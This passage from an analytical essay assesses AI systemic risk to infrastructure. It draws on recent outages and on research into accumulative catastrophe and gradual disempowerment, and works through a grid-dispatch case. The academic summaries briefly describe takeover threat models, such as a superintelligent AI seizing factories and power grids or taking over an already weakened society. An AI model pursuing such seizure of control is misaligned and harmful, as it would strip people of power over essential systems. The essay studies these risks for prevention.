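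The auditors had also criticised the FAA for running more than 11,000 upgrade projects without a master schedule. The agency replied that there were too many to coordinate and that it was developing an AI tool to help, which was still in testing.

### Six outages in six days

The flight stoppage was one of six prominent failures between 12 and 17 November. Microsoft's email service went down the day before the stoppage and stayed down for about 24 hours. Business Standard notes that staff at British hospitals and doctors' surgeries lost access to email and to systems they use to share patient information. JPMorgan Chase's banking services failed the following Monday. On Tuesday there were failures at Apple, at the hotel company Marriott and in the National Security Agency's classified internal network.

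The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* lists the explanations given for the failures. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers under certain loads, JPMorgan an internal software bug, Apple an internal update, and the National Security Agency scheduled maintenance. Officials said they had no evidence of a coordinated attack.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested a different kind of link. He said AI can now find security flaws in huge numbers of systems very quickly, which puts companies and agencies under pressure to patch them immediately and often all at once. On this view, AI contributes to outages even when it isn't running anything in the organisations that fail. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also explained the outages by saying that many institutions were patching and upgrading vulnerable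 old systems at the same time, but he did not blame AI.

The mechanism is plausible. Suppose a company installs 10 patches a month, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious outage. The company would have a serious outage about every eight years. If AI raises the number to 100 patches a month, and hurried testing doubles the risk of each, it would have one about every five months. Delaying patches is also dangerous, because attackers have the same tools. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed, and build an attack on anyone who had not yet installed the update.

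It is unclear whether this happened in November. Warner's explanation doesn't fit the flight stoppage well, since the router was part of a planned replacement of copper wire and the technician had first tried to install it three weeks earlier. The hidden defect at Microsoft and the bug at JPMorgan could have had many causes. The explanation is easier to reconcile with Apple's update and the National Security Agency's maintenance, but nobody has published evidence that a flaw found by AI prompted either. Investigators could test the explanation by checking the change records to see whether each change was a security fix, who found the flaw, and how much less testing the fix got than usual.

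Some experts thought the timing alone was enough evidence of a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. The probability of a coincidence depends on how many organisations have outages that would make the news. Suppose there are 50, each with one serious outage a year at a random time. Six or more outages would then fall in the same week about once in 40 years. With 200 such organisations, this would happen in about one week in five. Journalists also notice more outages in the week after a national flight stoppage than in a quiet week.

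Warner's idea deserves a proper test because it would change how dependencies are mapped. A utility that uses no AI would still be exposed to it through the number of changes its suppliers make. Failures would also tend to cluster, since organisations that share software would be patching the same flaw in the same week.

### The CrowdStrike update

The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 is the best precedent for a security fix that does more damage than most attacks. CrowdStrike, whose software monitors computers for signs of intrusion, sent its Windows customers a small file of new detection rules that morning. The file used 21 data fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing field, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

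CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged disproportionately to organisations that take security seriously, including airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

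CrowdStrike distributed the faulty file automatically, but withdrawing it did not repair computers that could no longer start. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, so much of the recovery depended on how many technicians could get to the machines. If each of the 8.5 million machines took 15 minutes, the repairs would have taken more than two million hours of work. It took ten days for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to come back online.

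In its analysis, CrowdStrike explained why testing had missed the error. Earlier rule files of the same type had worked because none had made the program check the 21st field. These successes were a little like the 68 trouble-free routers, because they too came from cases without the one condition that mattered. CrowdStrike had let customers delay new versions of the program, but sent rule files to everyone at once to keep up with attackers. It has since begun to release rule files in stages.

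CrowdStrike uses machine learning to detect attacks, but AI had no reported role in the crash, which happened when ordinary code read a faulty file. The crash is still the clearest example here of a common-cause failure.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, roughly 60% of demand at the time.

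In this blackout the voltage rose too high, whereas most large blackouts involve overloaded lines or too little power. Spanish government investigators and a panel of European grid experts found that too few power stations were actively holding the voltage down that day. The steps that operators took to calm unusual swings in the grid that morning also pushed the voltage up. When it passed a certain level, generators disconnected to avoid damage, some earlier than they should have. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect.

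As generation disappeared, automatic protection relays cut off customers, as engineers had designed them to do in a power shortage. But this blackout had begun with high voltage, and cutting off customers raised the voltage further because lightly loaded lines push it up.

Operators restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and with power from France and Morocco. They restored Portugal's transmission network in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 15 and a half. Meanwhile, trains stopped between stations, card payments failed, and mobile networks gradually lost coverage as their batteries ran down. Press reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including those of three members of a family who breathed fumes from a home generator.

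People had foreseen part of this. High voltage was a known problem in Spain, and regulators had spent years discussing new rules for controlling it. Two months before the blackout, the parent company of Spain's grid operator warned investors that some renewable plants could not cope with disturbances and might disconnect. But the European panel said cascading high voltage had never before caused a total blackout in Europe. The investigators did not identify AI as a cause.

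### The Amazon cloud outage

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 came from software that was supposed to keep a service reachable. Computers find a service on the internet by looking up its address in a directory. In northern Virginia, an automatic system kept the addresses up to date for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. For safety, several copies of the updating program worked independently.

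One copy ran unusually late and overwrote the current list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. DynamoDB was still there, but other systems could not find it. Amazon calls this a latent race condition, a hidden fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order.

Engineers restored the database's address after a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's rented servers lost contact with many of its machines. It then became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to all of them at once. Amazon admitted that it had no established procedure for recovering from this, so its engineers had to work one out carefully. Later, automatic health checks wrongly took working equipment out of service because new servers had joined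 before their network connections were ready.

The failure affected messaging apps, payment services, British banks and the UK's tax authority, among others. Companies that had never bought anything from Amazon also lost services, because their suppliers were Amazon customers. The public explanation of the cause comes from Amazon, which described conventional automation with no AI in it. Amazon switched off the address-updating system worldwide until it could fix the fault.

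Operators of AI services should study this case most closely, because a bank that rents an AI model through a cloud would lose it in the same way, however good the model was. Anyone who estimated the total restoration time from the repair of the original fault would have been wrong by about twelve hours.

### The lost load in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. About 60 data centres disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power. Demand fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts almost at once.

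No customer lost power against their will. The computers kept running on batteries and generators, and each data centre worked as its owner intended. But grid operators suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more supply than demand. The frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to lower the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, found that the data centres' protection settings were the cause. Many of the centres counted voltage dips and, after three within a minute, switched to backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand, which took hours. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but had paid much less attention to a sudden drop in demand of the same size.

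AI is closer to the cause in this failure than in the other four, though only as a customer for electricity. Data centres also run services such as video and email, and the official review does not attribute the lost load to any one kind of computing. But more AI means more and larger data centres, and if they all use similar settings, the next disturbance could disconnect far more than 1,500 megawatts. The 2024 case is the most useful of the five for a planner because it revealed a path to failure that no one had planned for and did almost no harm.

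### What the five failures have in common

| Failure | What people had foreseen | What came back, and how fast | What did not | What contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia data centres, July 2024 | Loss of a large generator, but not of as much demand | Normal voltage soon; data-centre load within hours | Nothing significant | Backup power at the data centres; operators lowering the voltage |
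| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty updates in general, but not this untested field | About 99% of sensors in ten days | Billions of dollars; cancelled flights and appointments | Withdrawal of the file after 78 minutes; repairs by hand |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | High voltage and disconnecting plants, but not a total collapse | Transmission grid in 12 to 15.5 hours | At least seven lives | Automatic separation from the rest of Europe |
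| Amazon, October 2025 | Loss of a cloud region, but not the fault or the slow restart | Database address in about 2.6 hours; everything in about 14.5 | Lost work and sales | Manual repair; limits on new requests |
| American flights, November 2026 | Disruption from rushed upgrades, but not the spread from one site | Departures in 4.4 hours; schedules in three days | Missed trips; a lost weekend | Ground stop after 18 minutes; blocking two sites |

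The third column gives considerable support to the view that systemic risks are usually reversible. Every service recovered, four of the five within a day, in places with very different technology and regulators. Nobody had to rebuild a grid or a network from scratch. Those responsible also made specific changes afterwards, such as CrowdStrike's move to staged releases.

The second column is much less reassuring. In most cases people had described the type of failure beforehand, sometimes in an official warning, but in none of the five did they publicly identify the path it would take. That makes preparation harder. A general warning about rushed upgrades would not have given a controller in Ohio a reason to worry about a radio site in Arkansas. Later repairs mostly close the path that the last failure took. The FAA knew after 2009 that a badly configured router could disrupt air traffic,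 but the same kind of disruption happened again.

In all five failures, a safeguard helped to spread the problem. The backup copper line carried the flood of signals. CrowdStrike's security program crashed the computers it was meant to protect. Spanish generators disconnected to avoid damage, Amazon's clean-up program deleted the last working address, and Virginia's data centres protected their own computers in a way that harmed the grid. An assessor who adds up a system's safeguards will therefore overestimate how safe it is, unless someone has also checked how each safeguard affects neighbouring systems when it operates.

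Containing a failure did not always require understanding it. The FAA grounded planes long before it knew about El Dorado, and the lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically within seconds. CrowdStrike found its mistake quickly but still had the slowest recovery of the five cases. It met the timing condition for stopping the spread only after millions of computers were down.

No AI system failed in these five cases, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They do show conditions that an AI failure would encounter as it spread through the same networks, including shared suppliers, untested restarts and safeguards that act together.

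### Why a record of survived failures is biased

Society recovered from every failure in the table, but the table relies on investigations, which need a country that still works well enough to fund them. This bias matters little for moderately bad outcomes. If a blackout had ruined Spain, people in other countries would have recorded it, so the absence of such cases is evidence that they are rare. The table can't show how likely a failure is if it would leave nobody to record it.

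If 1,000 separate societies each faced one severe failure every ten years, and each failure had a 10% chance of destroying the society, about 590 would be left after 50 years. A historian in any of those 590 would find five failures and five recoveries, the same record as if the risk had been zero, and might conclude that severe failures are always reversible.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. They argued that people will underestimate the frequency of any event that would have prevented them from being here to count it. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. He argues that people are more likely to survive when the risk is low, so they should treat their survival as ordinary evidence of a low risk.

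The dispute matters less for infrastructure than it might seem, because the evidence is weak even if Thomas is right. In the example, a society would be certain to survive the 50 years if the risk were zero, and would have a 59% chance of surviving if the risk were 10%. Survival is therefore only 1.7 times as likely in the safe world as in the dangerous one. Someone who first thought the two worlds equally likely should still, after surviving, put the chance of living in the dangerous one at 37%.

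People recovered from each of these failures with the help of something the failure had not reached. Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco, whose grids had stayed up. More than 99% of the world's Windows computers never received CrowdStrike's file, and technicians could use them to look up the repair. During the FAA failure, planes could land because some radios and radar feeds still worked. An assessor can learn more from measuring how much of that help was available, and how close the failure came to it, than from adding another recovery to the list.

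## Whether recoverable failures can add up to a catastrophe

An assessor who examines one failure at a time will usually find some source of help that the failure didn't affect. But judging each system recoverable on its own doesn't show whether any help would be left after ten failures.

Much of the dispute about whether recoverable failures accumulate is about how much of its emergency reserve a country rebuilds between them. A country might start with a reserve (rested repair crews, spare transformers, money, public trust) of 100 units, use 30 in each large failure, and rebuild 25 before the next. It would recover from the first fifteen failures. The sixteenth would be no bigger, but only 25 units would be left, which is too few to cover it. An assessor who asked only whether service came back would have called all of the first fifteen reversible. If the country rebuilt 30 units each time,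 it could go on indefinitely, and if people learned enough from each failure to add 35, it would become safer.

Several harms may together reduce society's capacity to recover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that disruption from AI may come as a cascade of various harms instead of distinct events. For example, a blackout and a wave of fake videos could both reduce public trust. An energy regulator would record the blackout and a media regulator would record the videos, but neither would record the combined loss of trust.

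### A collapse without a single cause

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one itself. They took this idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push governments to build or use worse weapons.

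*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, very large event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing factories and power grids to pursue a single goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, perhaps with many local recoveries along the way, until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Ord had defined existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes the accumulative route.

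Her illustration is set in 2040 and would defeat the three tests at different points:

1. AI-made falsehoods, attacks through household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 each do limited damage. People could foresee every type of harm on the list, but not the path or size of their joint effect.
2. Distrust and economic instability weaken the institutions that would have to respond. This defeats manageability, because decisions take longer and fewer people follow them.
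3. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Its timing is unforeseeable.
4. Markets crash, riots spread, and AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors because conditions have changed. Manageability fails again, as every sector needs help together.
5. Governments absorbed in their own crises can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Reversibility fails because no unaffected neighbour is left to help with the restart.

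The scenario assumes that many separate AI systems cause disruption, that the disruption spreads between connected parts of society, that the harms amplify one another, and that society's ability to correct itself shrinks as the harms build up. The first two assumptions are easy to accept after the failures of 2024 to 2026. The argument depends mainly on the last two, which Kasirzadeh supports with systems theory and examples rather than measurements. She leaves finding the critical thresholds to later research.

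The story is also a poor test of its hypothesis. If society had become fragile enough, a modest shock should be able to bring it down. But the shock in the story leaves billions of people without power, which would be a disaster even in a society with full reserves. A better illustration would use a hypothetical blackout the size of the Iberian one and explain why Spain couldn't restart after it.

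### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well both because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of its output for over a century. Even dictators need soldiers and officials. If AI could do this work more cheaply, institutions would need people less, and votes and strikes would probably lose force as a result.

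A power company, for example, has a strong commercial reason to keep homes supplied today, because households pay a large part of its income. If data centres came to provide 95% of that income and AI ran the control room, the company would lose little by cutting off households in a winter shortage. A regulator could forbid this, but only if the government still had a reason to side with the households.

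| Step in the argument | Test it would defeat |
|---|---|
| Firms and governments hand work to AI because those that refuse fall behind | Reversibility: an organisation that goes back alone loses to its rivals |
| Institutions need people less, so strikes, taxes and consent carry less weight | Manageability: the people who would correct a drift lose their leverage |
| The economy keeps growing, and many people may be richer than before | Foreseeability: the usual warning signs look healthy |
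| Companies use their wealth to shape laws and opinion in favour of more AI | Manageability: politics can no longer restrain the economy |
| People can no longer command resources or influence outcomes | Reversibility: nobody able to restore their influence has a reason to |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. In one simple model they present, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so someone watching wages for signs of trouble would be reassured for most of the transition.

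The early stages need not involve AI working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first compete against teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person nominally in charge of all of it.

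This argument explains permanence better than Kasirzadeh's does, because the loss it describes removes the means of repair. Its weak point is the claim that people would let the process run that far. Labour's share of income has been stable for a century, which suggests that the economy kept depending on human labour through earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones, while AI may eventually do the harder ones too.

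### What the research on polycrisis adds

A polycrisis is a set of crises in different systems that together do more harm than they would separately. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023), from the Cascade Institute, called the term "a buzzword with little substantive content" and argued for a precise framework.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, splits the idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to make the total harm much worse, and the total will amount to an existential catastrophe. He starts from the fairly ordinary assumptions that no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions.

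His support for the second claim is the most useful part for infrastructure, because it explains how unrelated harms could drain the same reserve:

- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention. At its peaks, COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity for anything else.
- Wealthy people could buy their way out of the harm. If a public hospital shuts down, they can go to a private one, so they have less reason to fix the public one.
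- False information could keep people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

The COVID case shows that one emergency can reduce the capacity to deal with others, but not that AI's harms would be large enough to do the same or that the effect would last. For the third claim, Bales offers three routes: extreme concentration of power, control passing to competing AI systems, and an AI takeover that succeeds because society is already weak. He calls all three speculative and claims only that the model as a whole is plausible enough to deserve study.

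That is a modest claim, as some invented numbers show. Someone might give the first claim a 90% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 2% if both are. The chance of all three is 0.9%. A 0.9% chance of an existential catastrophe would be alarming, but the model would still be more than 99% likely to be wrong.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) starts with catastrophes that kill roughly 10% of humanity or more, and divides the risk into four parts. A hazard is the event that starts the harm. Vulnerability is whatever makes that event do serious damage to the system. Amplification is the process by which the harm outgrows its cause, as when one ship stuck in the Suez Canal in 2021 cost billions of dollars in trade. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, a utility that has retired its last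 manual forecaster carries a latent risk, because the loss does no harm until the AI stops.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue convincingly that a hazard's size is a poor guide to the size of the catastrophe. They also document growing connection. Air passengers, for example, doubled from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019. It is plausible, but not established, that the world has become more vulnerable overall, because connections absorb small shocks even though they spread large ones, as the paper accepts. The paper presents no new data, and its authors say that their framework is not a complete causal model. They cite Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, on how AI could destabilise society before it reaches human level, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

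### Why the failures might not add up

People usually react to harm, and their reactions can restore a society's capacity to absorb further failures. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that the societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real ones contain unions, voters, rival elites and people who resist being pushed. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

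Jedlička's charge is slightly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies that gain from AI would spend part of what they gain on preventing this. Kasirzadeh mentions corrective feedback and treats the point at which it stops working as an open problem. But neither paper estimates how strong the opposition would be, so Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on something they leave out.

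The evidence is mixed on whether infrastructure operators learn from failures. Stock exchanges and CrowdStrike changed their procedures after theirs, but the FAA had a second router failure seventeen years after the first. Slow adoption of AI would at least give operators more time to learn.

Jedlička concludes that the worst disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before the AI itself arrives. Similarly, a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Opposition to AI could slow the accumulation of its harms but still cause a conflict that damages the same power lines and hospitals.

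Harms can also offset one another. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents several quieter harms, and AI inside government might increase the state's capacity to respond. Bales gives both examples but sets them aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen likewise chose not to weigh AI's benefits. That is a reasonable way to study a danger, but these papers therefore describe how society's capacity to cope with failures could be depleted and say little about how quickly it recovers.

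The harms may instead stay separate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that expected losses add up in the ordinary way even when failures are correlated. If two failures each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year and each cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $200 million a year whether they are independent or always happen together. Perfect correlation does raise the chance of both happening in the same year, from one in a hundred to one in ten.

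The expected cost changes only if one failure makes the other more expensive. If both bills double whenever the failures coincide, the expected cost is $220 million when they are independent and $400 million when they always coincide. An assessor who claims that the whole is worse than the sum of its parts therefore needs evidence of that extra cost, such as two repairs that need the same crew. A list of failures that happened in the same week doesn't show that one made another more expensive.

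### From severe disruption to permanent loss

Even if failures do add up, the result may be far smaller than an existential catastrophe. The deadliest of the five failures since 2024 killed at least seven people. An event that killed ten per cent of humanity would kill more than 800 million, over a hundred million times as many, and extinction would kill everyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse that leaves survivors unable ever to rebuild a viable civilisation, and the loss of people's influence over their future. Disruption need not lead to collapse, or collapse to extinction, because people live in scattered places, depend on modern technology to different degrees, and can adapt. Each step therefore needs its own evidence. Evidence of a long disruption isn't enough to show that the damage is permanent, since a society that hasn't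 recovered after ten years may recover after fifty.

They express the total risk as a sum:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once a catastrophe has happened. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% and Q were 99%, the first term would be 0.02%. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, which might involve no disaster. An assessor who looks only at blackouts and outages has in effect set the second term to zero.

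Q can also mislead as a measure of progress. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%, mostly by preventing the milder ones, so that Q falls from 90% to 80%. The catastrophes that could still happen are harder to recover from on average, but the first term has dropped from 1% to 0.8%.

By this standard, Kasirzadeh's scenario is incomplete. It ends in war and failing infrastructure, with recovery extremely difficult, but she doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries. In reply to a similar objection, she argues that today's world is far more connected than past civilisations were, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic showed how quickly harm can spread around the world, but it is poor evidence of irreversibility because most of the disrupted services came back.

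Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest why a collapse might become permanent. Earlier societies industrialised with coal and oil that were easy to reach, and most of that is gone. Survivors might also be too few and too scattered to cooperate. However, they could salvage metal from ruined cities instead of mining it. Nobody knows how these factors would balance, so researchers can describe how permanent collapse might happen but can't yet estimate how likely it is.

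The gap matters less to someone responsible for a grid or a hospital. A series of failures that ended with a million deaths would not be existential under any of these definitions, but a country would still want to stop it early.

### What accumulation would look like in the data

If recoverable failures were adding up, three trends should appear well before a collapse: recovery from comparable shocks should take longer each time, fallbacks should shrink, and more failures should spread from one sector to another. If societies were adapting fast enough, these trends would be flat or reversed.

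Slower recovery is the most direct sign that recoverable failures may be adding up to a catastrophe. Researchers picture a stable society as a ball in a valley. As the valley becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push, and a smaller push can send it over the edge. Slow recovery is also dangerous in itself because it makes failures more likely to overlap. With four large failures a year at random times, each taking a week to repair, there is about a 7% chance that the next will begin before the last is over. If repairs take eight weeks, the chance is 46%.

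No one appears to have published a series of recovery times that covers several sectors and separates failures involving AI from the rest. The five failures here are too few and too different to form one. If individual recovery times commonly differ from the typical one by a factor of three, an analyst would need about 33 failures before a change and 33 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that recovery times had doubled. At two large failures a year, each set of 33 would take more than 16 years to collect. Small outages and drills are far more frequent, so they would show a slowdown sooner. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn, however, that signals of this kind have so far been more useful for explaining past tipping points than for predicting new ones.

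Fallback capacity should be easier to measure, because a utility knows how many people can run its forecast by hand and how long its batteries last. But hardly anyone adds these figures up across a country. The evidence of skill loss among doctors is mixed, and there is little evidence on control room operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes tracking a society's resilience with indicators, but acknowledges that resilience is difficult to measure because so many variables affect it.

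There is at least a long record of shocks to draw on for failures that cross sectors. *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, by Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, combines existing databases of climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019, and counts how often different shocks struck the same country in the same year. Such pairs became more common up to 2000, after which the pattern changed. *Shocks and polycrises* (2025), a summary by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the institute behind the research, describes the clustering as statistically significant and a warning signal.

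The record is only limited evidence that recoverable failures accumulate into a catastrophe. It shows that shocks coincided, but not whether one caused another or made it worse. A country with three types of shock in a year has three pairs, while one with six types has fifteen, so better reporting alone could produce a steep rise in pairs. The researchers left out the size of the shocks because the databases measured it inconsistently, so we can't tell from the record whether recovery was getting harder.

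Some of the figures do not show a steady build-up. Technological shocks rose from about 25 a year in the 1970s to around 300 in the early 2000s, then fell to roughly 200 in the 2010s. That category covers accidents such as plane crashes, oil spills and gas leaks, and has no separate entry for software failures or power cuts. The data also stop in 2019, before most of the AI that worries Kasirzadeh existed.

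The signs of gradual disempowerment would be different. A lasting fall in labour's share of income, or in the share of government revenue that comes from people's work, would suggest that institutions were depending less on people. Neither would prove disempowerment, since the shares can fall for other reasons, and citizens could still hold real power over their governments and receive the gains through them. A better test would be whether people can still win when their interests conflict with those of the companies that run the AI, for example when a city and a data centre both want the last 500 megawatts on a cold night.

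## Deciding what the assessment requires

An assessor has to reach one decision from the results of the three tests. Suppose a system scores 0.9 for foreseeability, 0.1 for reversibility and 0.8 for manageability, where 1 is best. The average score of 0.6 looks acceptable, but the lowest score of 0.1 does not.

### When to average and when one failed test decides

Averaging the test results makes sense only if a strength on one test makes up for a weakness on another. For instance, if an insurer's AI makes mistakes that are hard to foresee, but staff can correct each one within a day and compensate the customer, the easy correction largely makes up for the surprise. Foreseeability is less able to make up for irreversibility, because having predicted a failure doesn't help to undo it once it has happened.

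Another approach treats the tests as barriers. Read the scores as a 90% chance that people foresee and prevent a failure, an 80% chance that operators contain one that happens anyway, and a 10% chance that people can repair the damage if it gets through. If the barriers are independent, the chance of lasting damage each time a failure threatens is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.8%

If a single cause can defeat all three barriers, the chance of lasting damage could be as high as 10%. It can't be higher because lasting damage requires the strongest barrier to fail, and the chance of that is 10%.

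Whether a 1.8% or 10% chance is tolerable depends on the damage. For a $10,000 loss, the expected cost is $180 to $1,000 each time, while for an event that kills a thousand people, it is 18 to 100 deaths. Neither the average nor the lowest score reflects the size of the damage, so the assessor should first ask how large the worst credible permanent harm would be.

Averaging the test results is reasonable when the permanent harm is small. It also lets a regulator with hundreds of systems decide quickly which to examine first. When the permanent harm could be large, one failed test should decide the outcome, and a test that nobody has carried out should count as failed.

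Taken literally, though, this rule would forbid almost everything. Nobody can reverse a death, so any AI in a hospital or a control room would fail the reversibility test. Failing that test should instead raise the standard for foreseeability and manageability. If lasting damage may follow at most one in 1,000 threatened failures, a system that scores 0.9 for foreseeability and 0.1 for reversibility needs about 0.99 for manageability.

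Safety-critical industries set such limits beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An airline that misses its safety limit can't compensate with better performance on other measures, such as punctuality.

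Robust decision making can help when nobody has good probabilities. Analysts test the options against many possible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that climate planners use this method widely, but that it is largely untested for the most advanced AI. For infrastructure, the analysis should always include a future in which every other operator buys the same system.

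### An AI that dispatches power for a regional grid

The region in this example is invented and its numbers are illustrative. It has 4 million people and a winter demand of about 10,000 megawatts. An AI system forecasts demand and dispatches power, meaning it sets each power station's output every five minutes. The region holds 1,000 megawatts in reserve and can import another 1,000 from four neighbouring grids, which use other forecasting models.

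The dependency map shows that the AI runs on a rented cloud and uses weather data that the neighbours also buy. If the AI stops, power stations hold their last setting until an older program on the utility's own computers takes over. To restart quickly after a blackout, the region would need power from its neighbours and working telephone exchanges, whose batteries last eight hours.

**The risk is partly foreseeable.** In the assessor's test on the 1,800 days of 20 past winters, the AI underestimates demand by more than 1,000 megawatts on 18 days (1%). This type of failure is well known, and the map shows much of the path it would take. Its maximum size is unknown, because 1,800 days are too few to rule out a larger error. Forecasters can give several days' warning of severe cold, but not of an error in the AI.

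**Reversibility is partial.** Nine of the 12 operators have run the grid with the older program in the past year, so the utility can stop using the AI. Restarting after a blackout would take 14 hours with the neighbours' help, and the telephone exchanges would get power back in the sixth hour. Deaths from cold could not be reversed, so the regulator has set a limit of one regional blackout from this cause in 1,000 winters.

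The risk passes the manageability test. In an unannounced drill, staff took 12 minutes to detect a bad forecast, 8 to decide what to do and 25 to bring extra power stations up to full output, 45 minutes in all. On the worst morning on record, the gap between demand and scheduled supply grew by 25 megawatts a minute. At that rate, 2,000 megawatts of reserves and imports would last 80 minutes, 35 more than staff needed in the drill.

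The AI makes about 0.9 large errors in a 90-day winter. If imports are unavailable on 2% of those days, the region runs short once in 56 winters. If one shortage in 50 leads to a regional blackout, a blackout happens once in about 2,800 winters, which is within the limit.

The regulator lets the AI dispatch power, provided the utility keeps the older program running and repeats the drill every year. The main weakness of this decision is that an error growing twice as fast as any on record would use up the reserves and imports in 40 minutes, before the operators were ready.

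Three years later, all four neighbours have bought the same model. When it underestimates demand in a cold spell, it now often does so in all five regions, and imports are unavailable on 60% of the bad days.

| | Neighbours use other models | Neighbours use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors in the region | 0.9 a winter | 0.9 a winter |
| Imports unavailable on those days | 2% | 60% |
| Time until supplies run out if the gap grows as fast as on the worst morning on record | 80 minutes, with imports | 40 minutes, without imports |
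| Time operators need | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Shortages | Once in 56 winters | About once in 2 winters |
| Regional blackouts | Once in 2,800 winters | Once in 93 winters |
| Telephone exchanges get power back | Hour 6 | Hour 11, after batteries run out |

Nothing inside the region has changed, and the AI is as accurate as before. But the system now fails the manageability test by five minutes, and a restart would be much harder because neighbouring regions might also be without power. The AI should go back to only giving advice until the utility has dealt with these problems.

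An obvious remedy is to let the alarm switch control to the older program automatically. That saves the eight minutes staff spend deciding, but leaves a margin of only three minutes. Another 500 megawatts of reserves would add 20 minutes, but would cost much more. The utility could also stop the AI from departing from the older program's schedule by more than 500 megawatts, so a large error could happen only if both were wrong. If the older program is also badly wrong on one in ten of the AI's bad days, a blackout would happen about once in 930 winters. That is slightly more often than the limit allows, so the utility would need a second measure.

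The utility could also buy a different model. That would restore most of the benefit of imports even if the neighbours changed nothing, provided the new model was wrong on different days from theirs. It should check this against the 18 bad days in its records, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

### What each mistake costs

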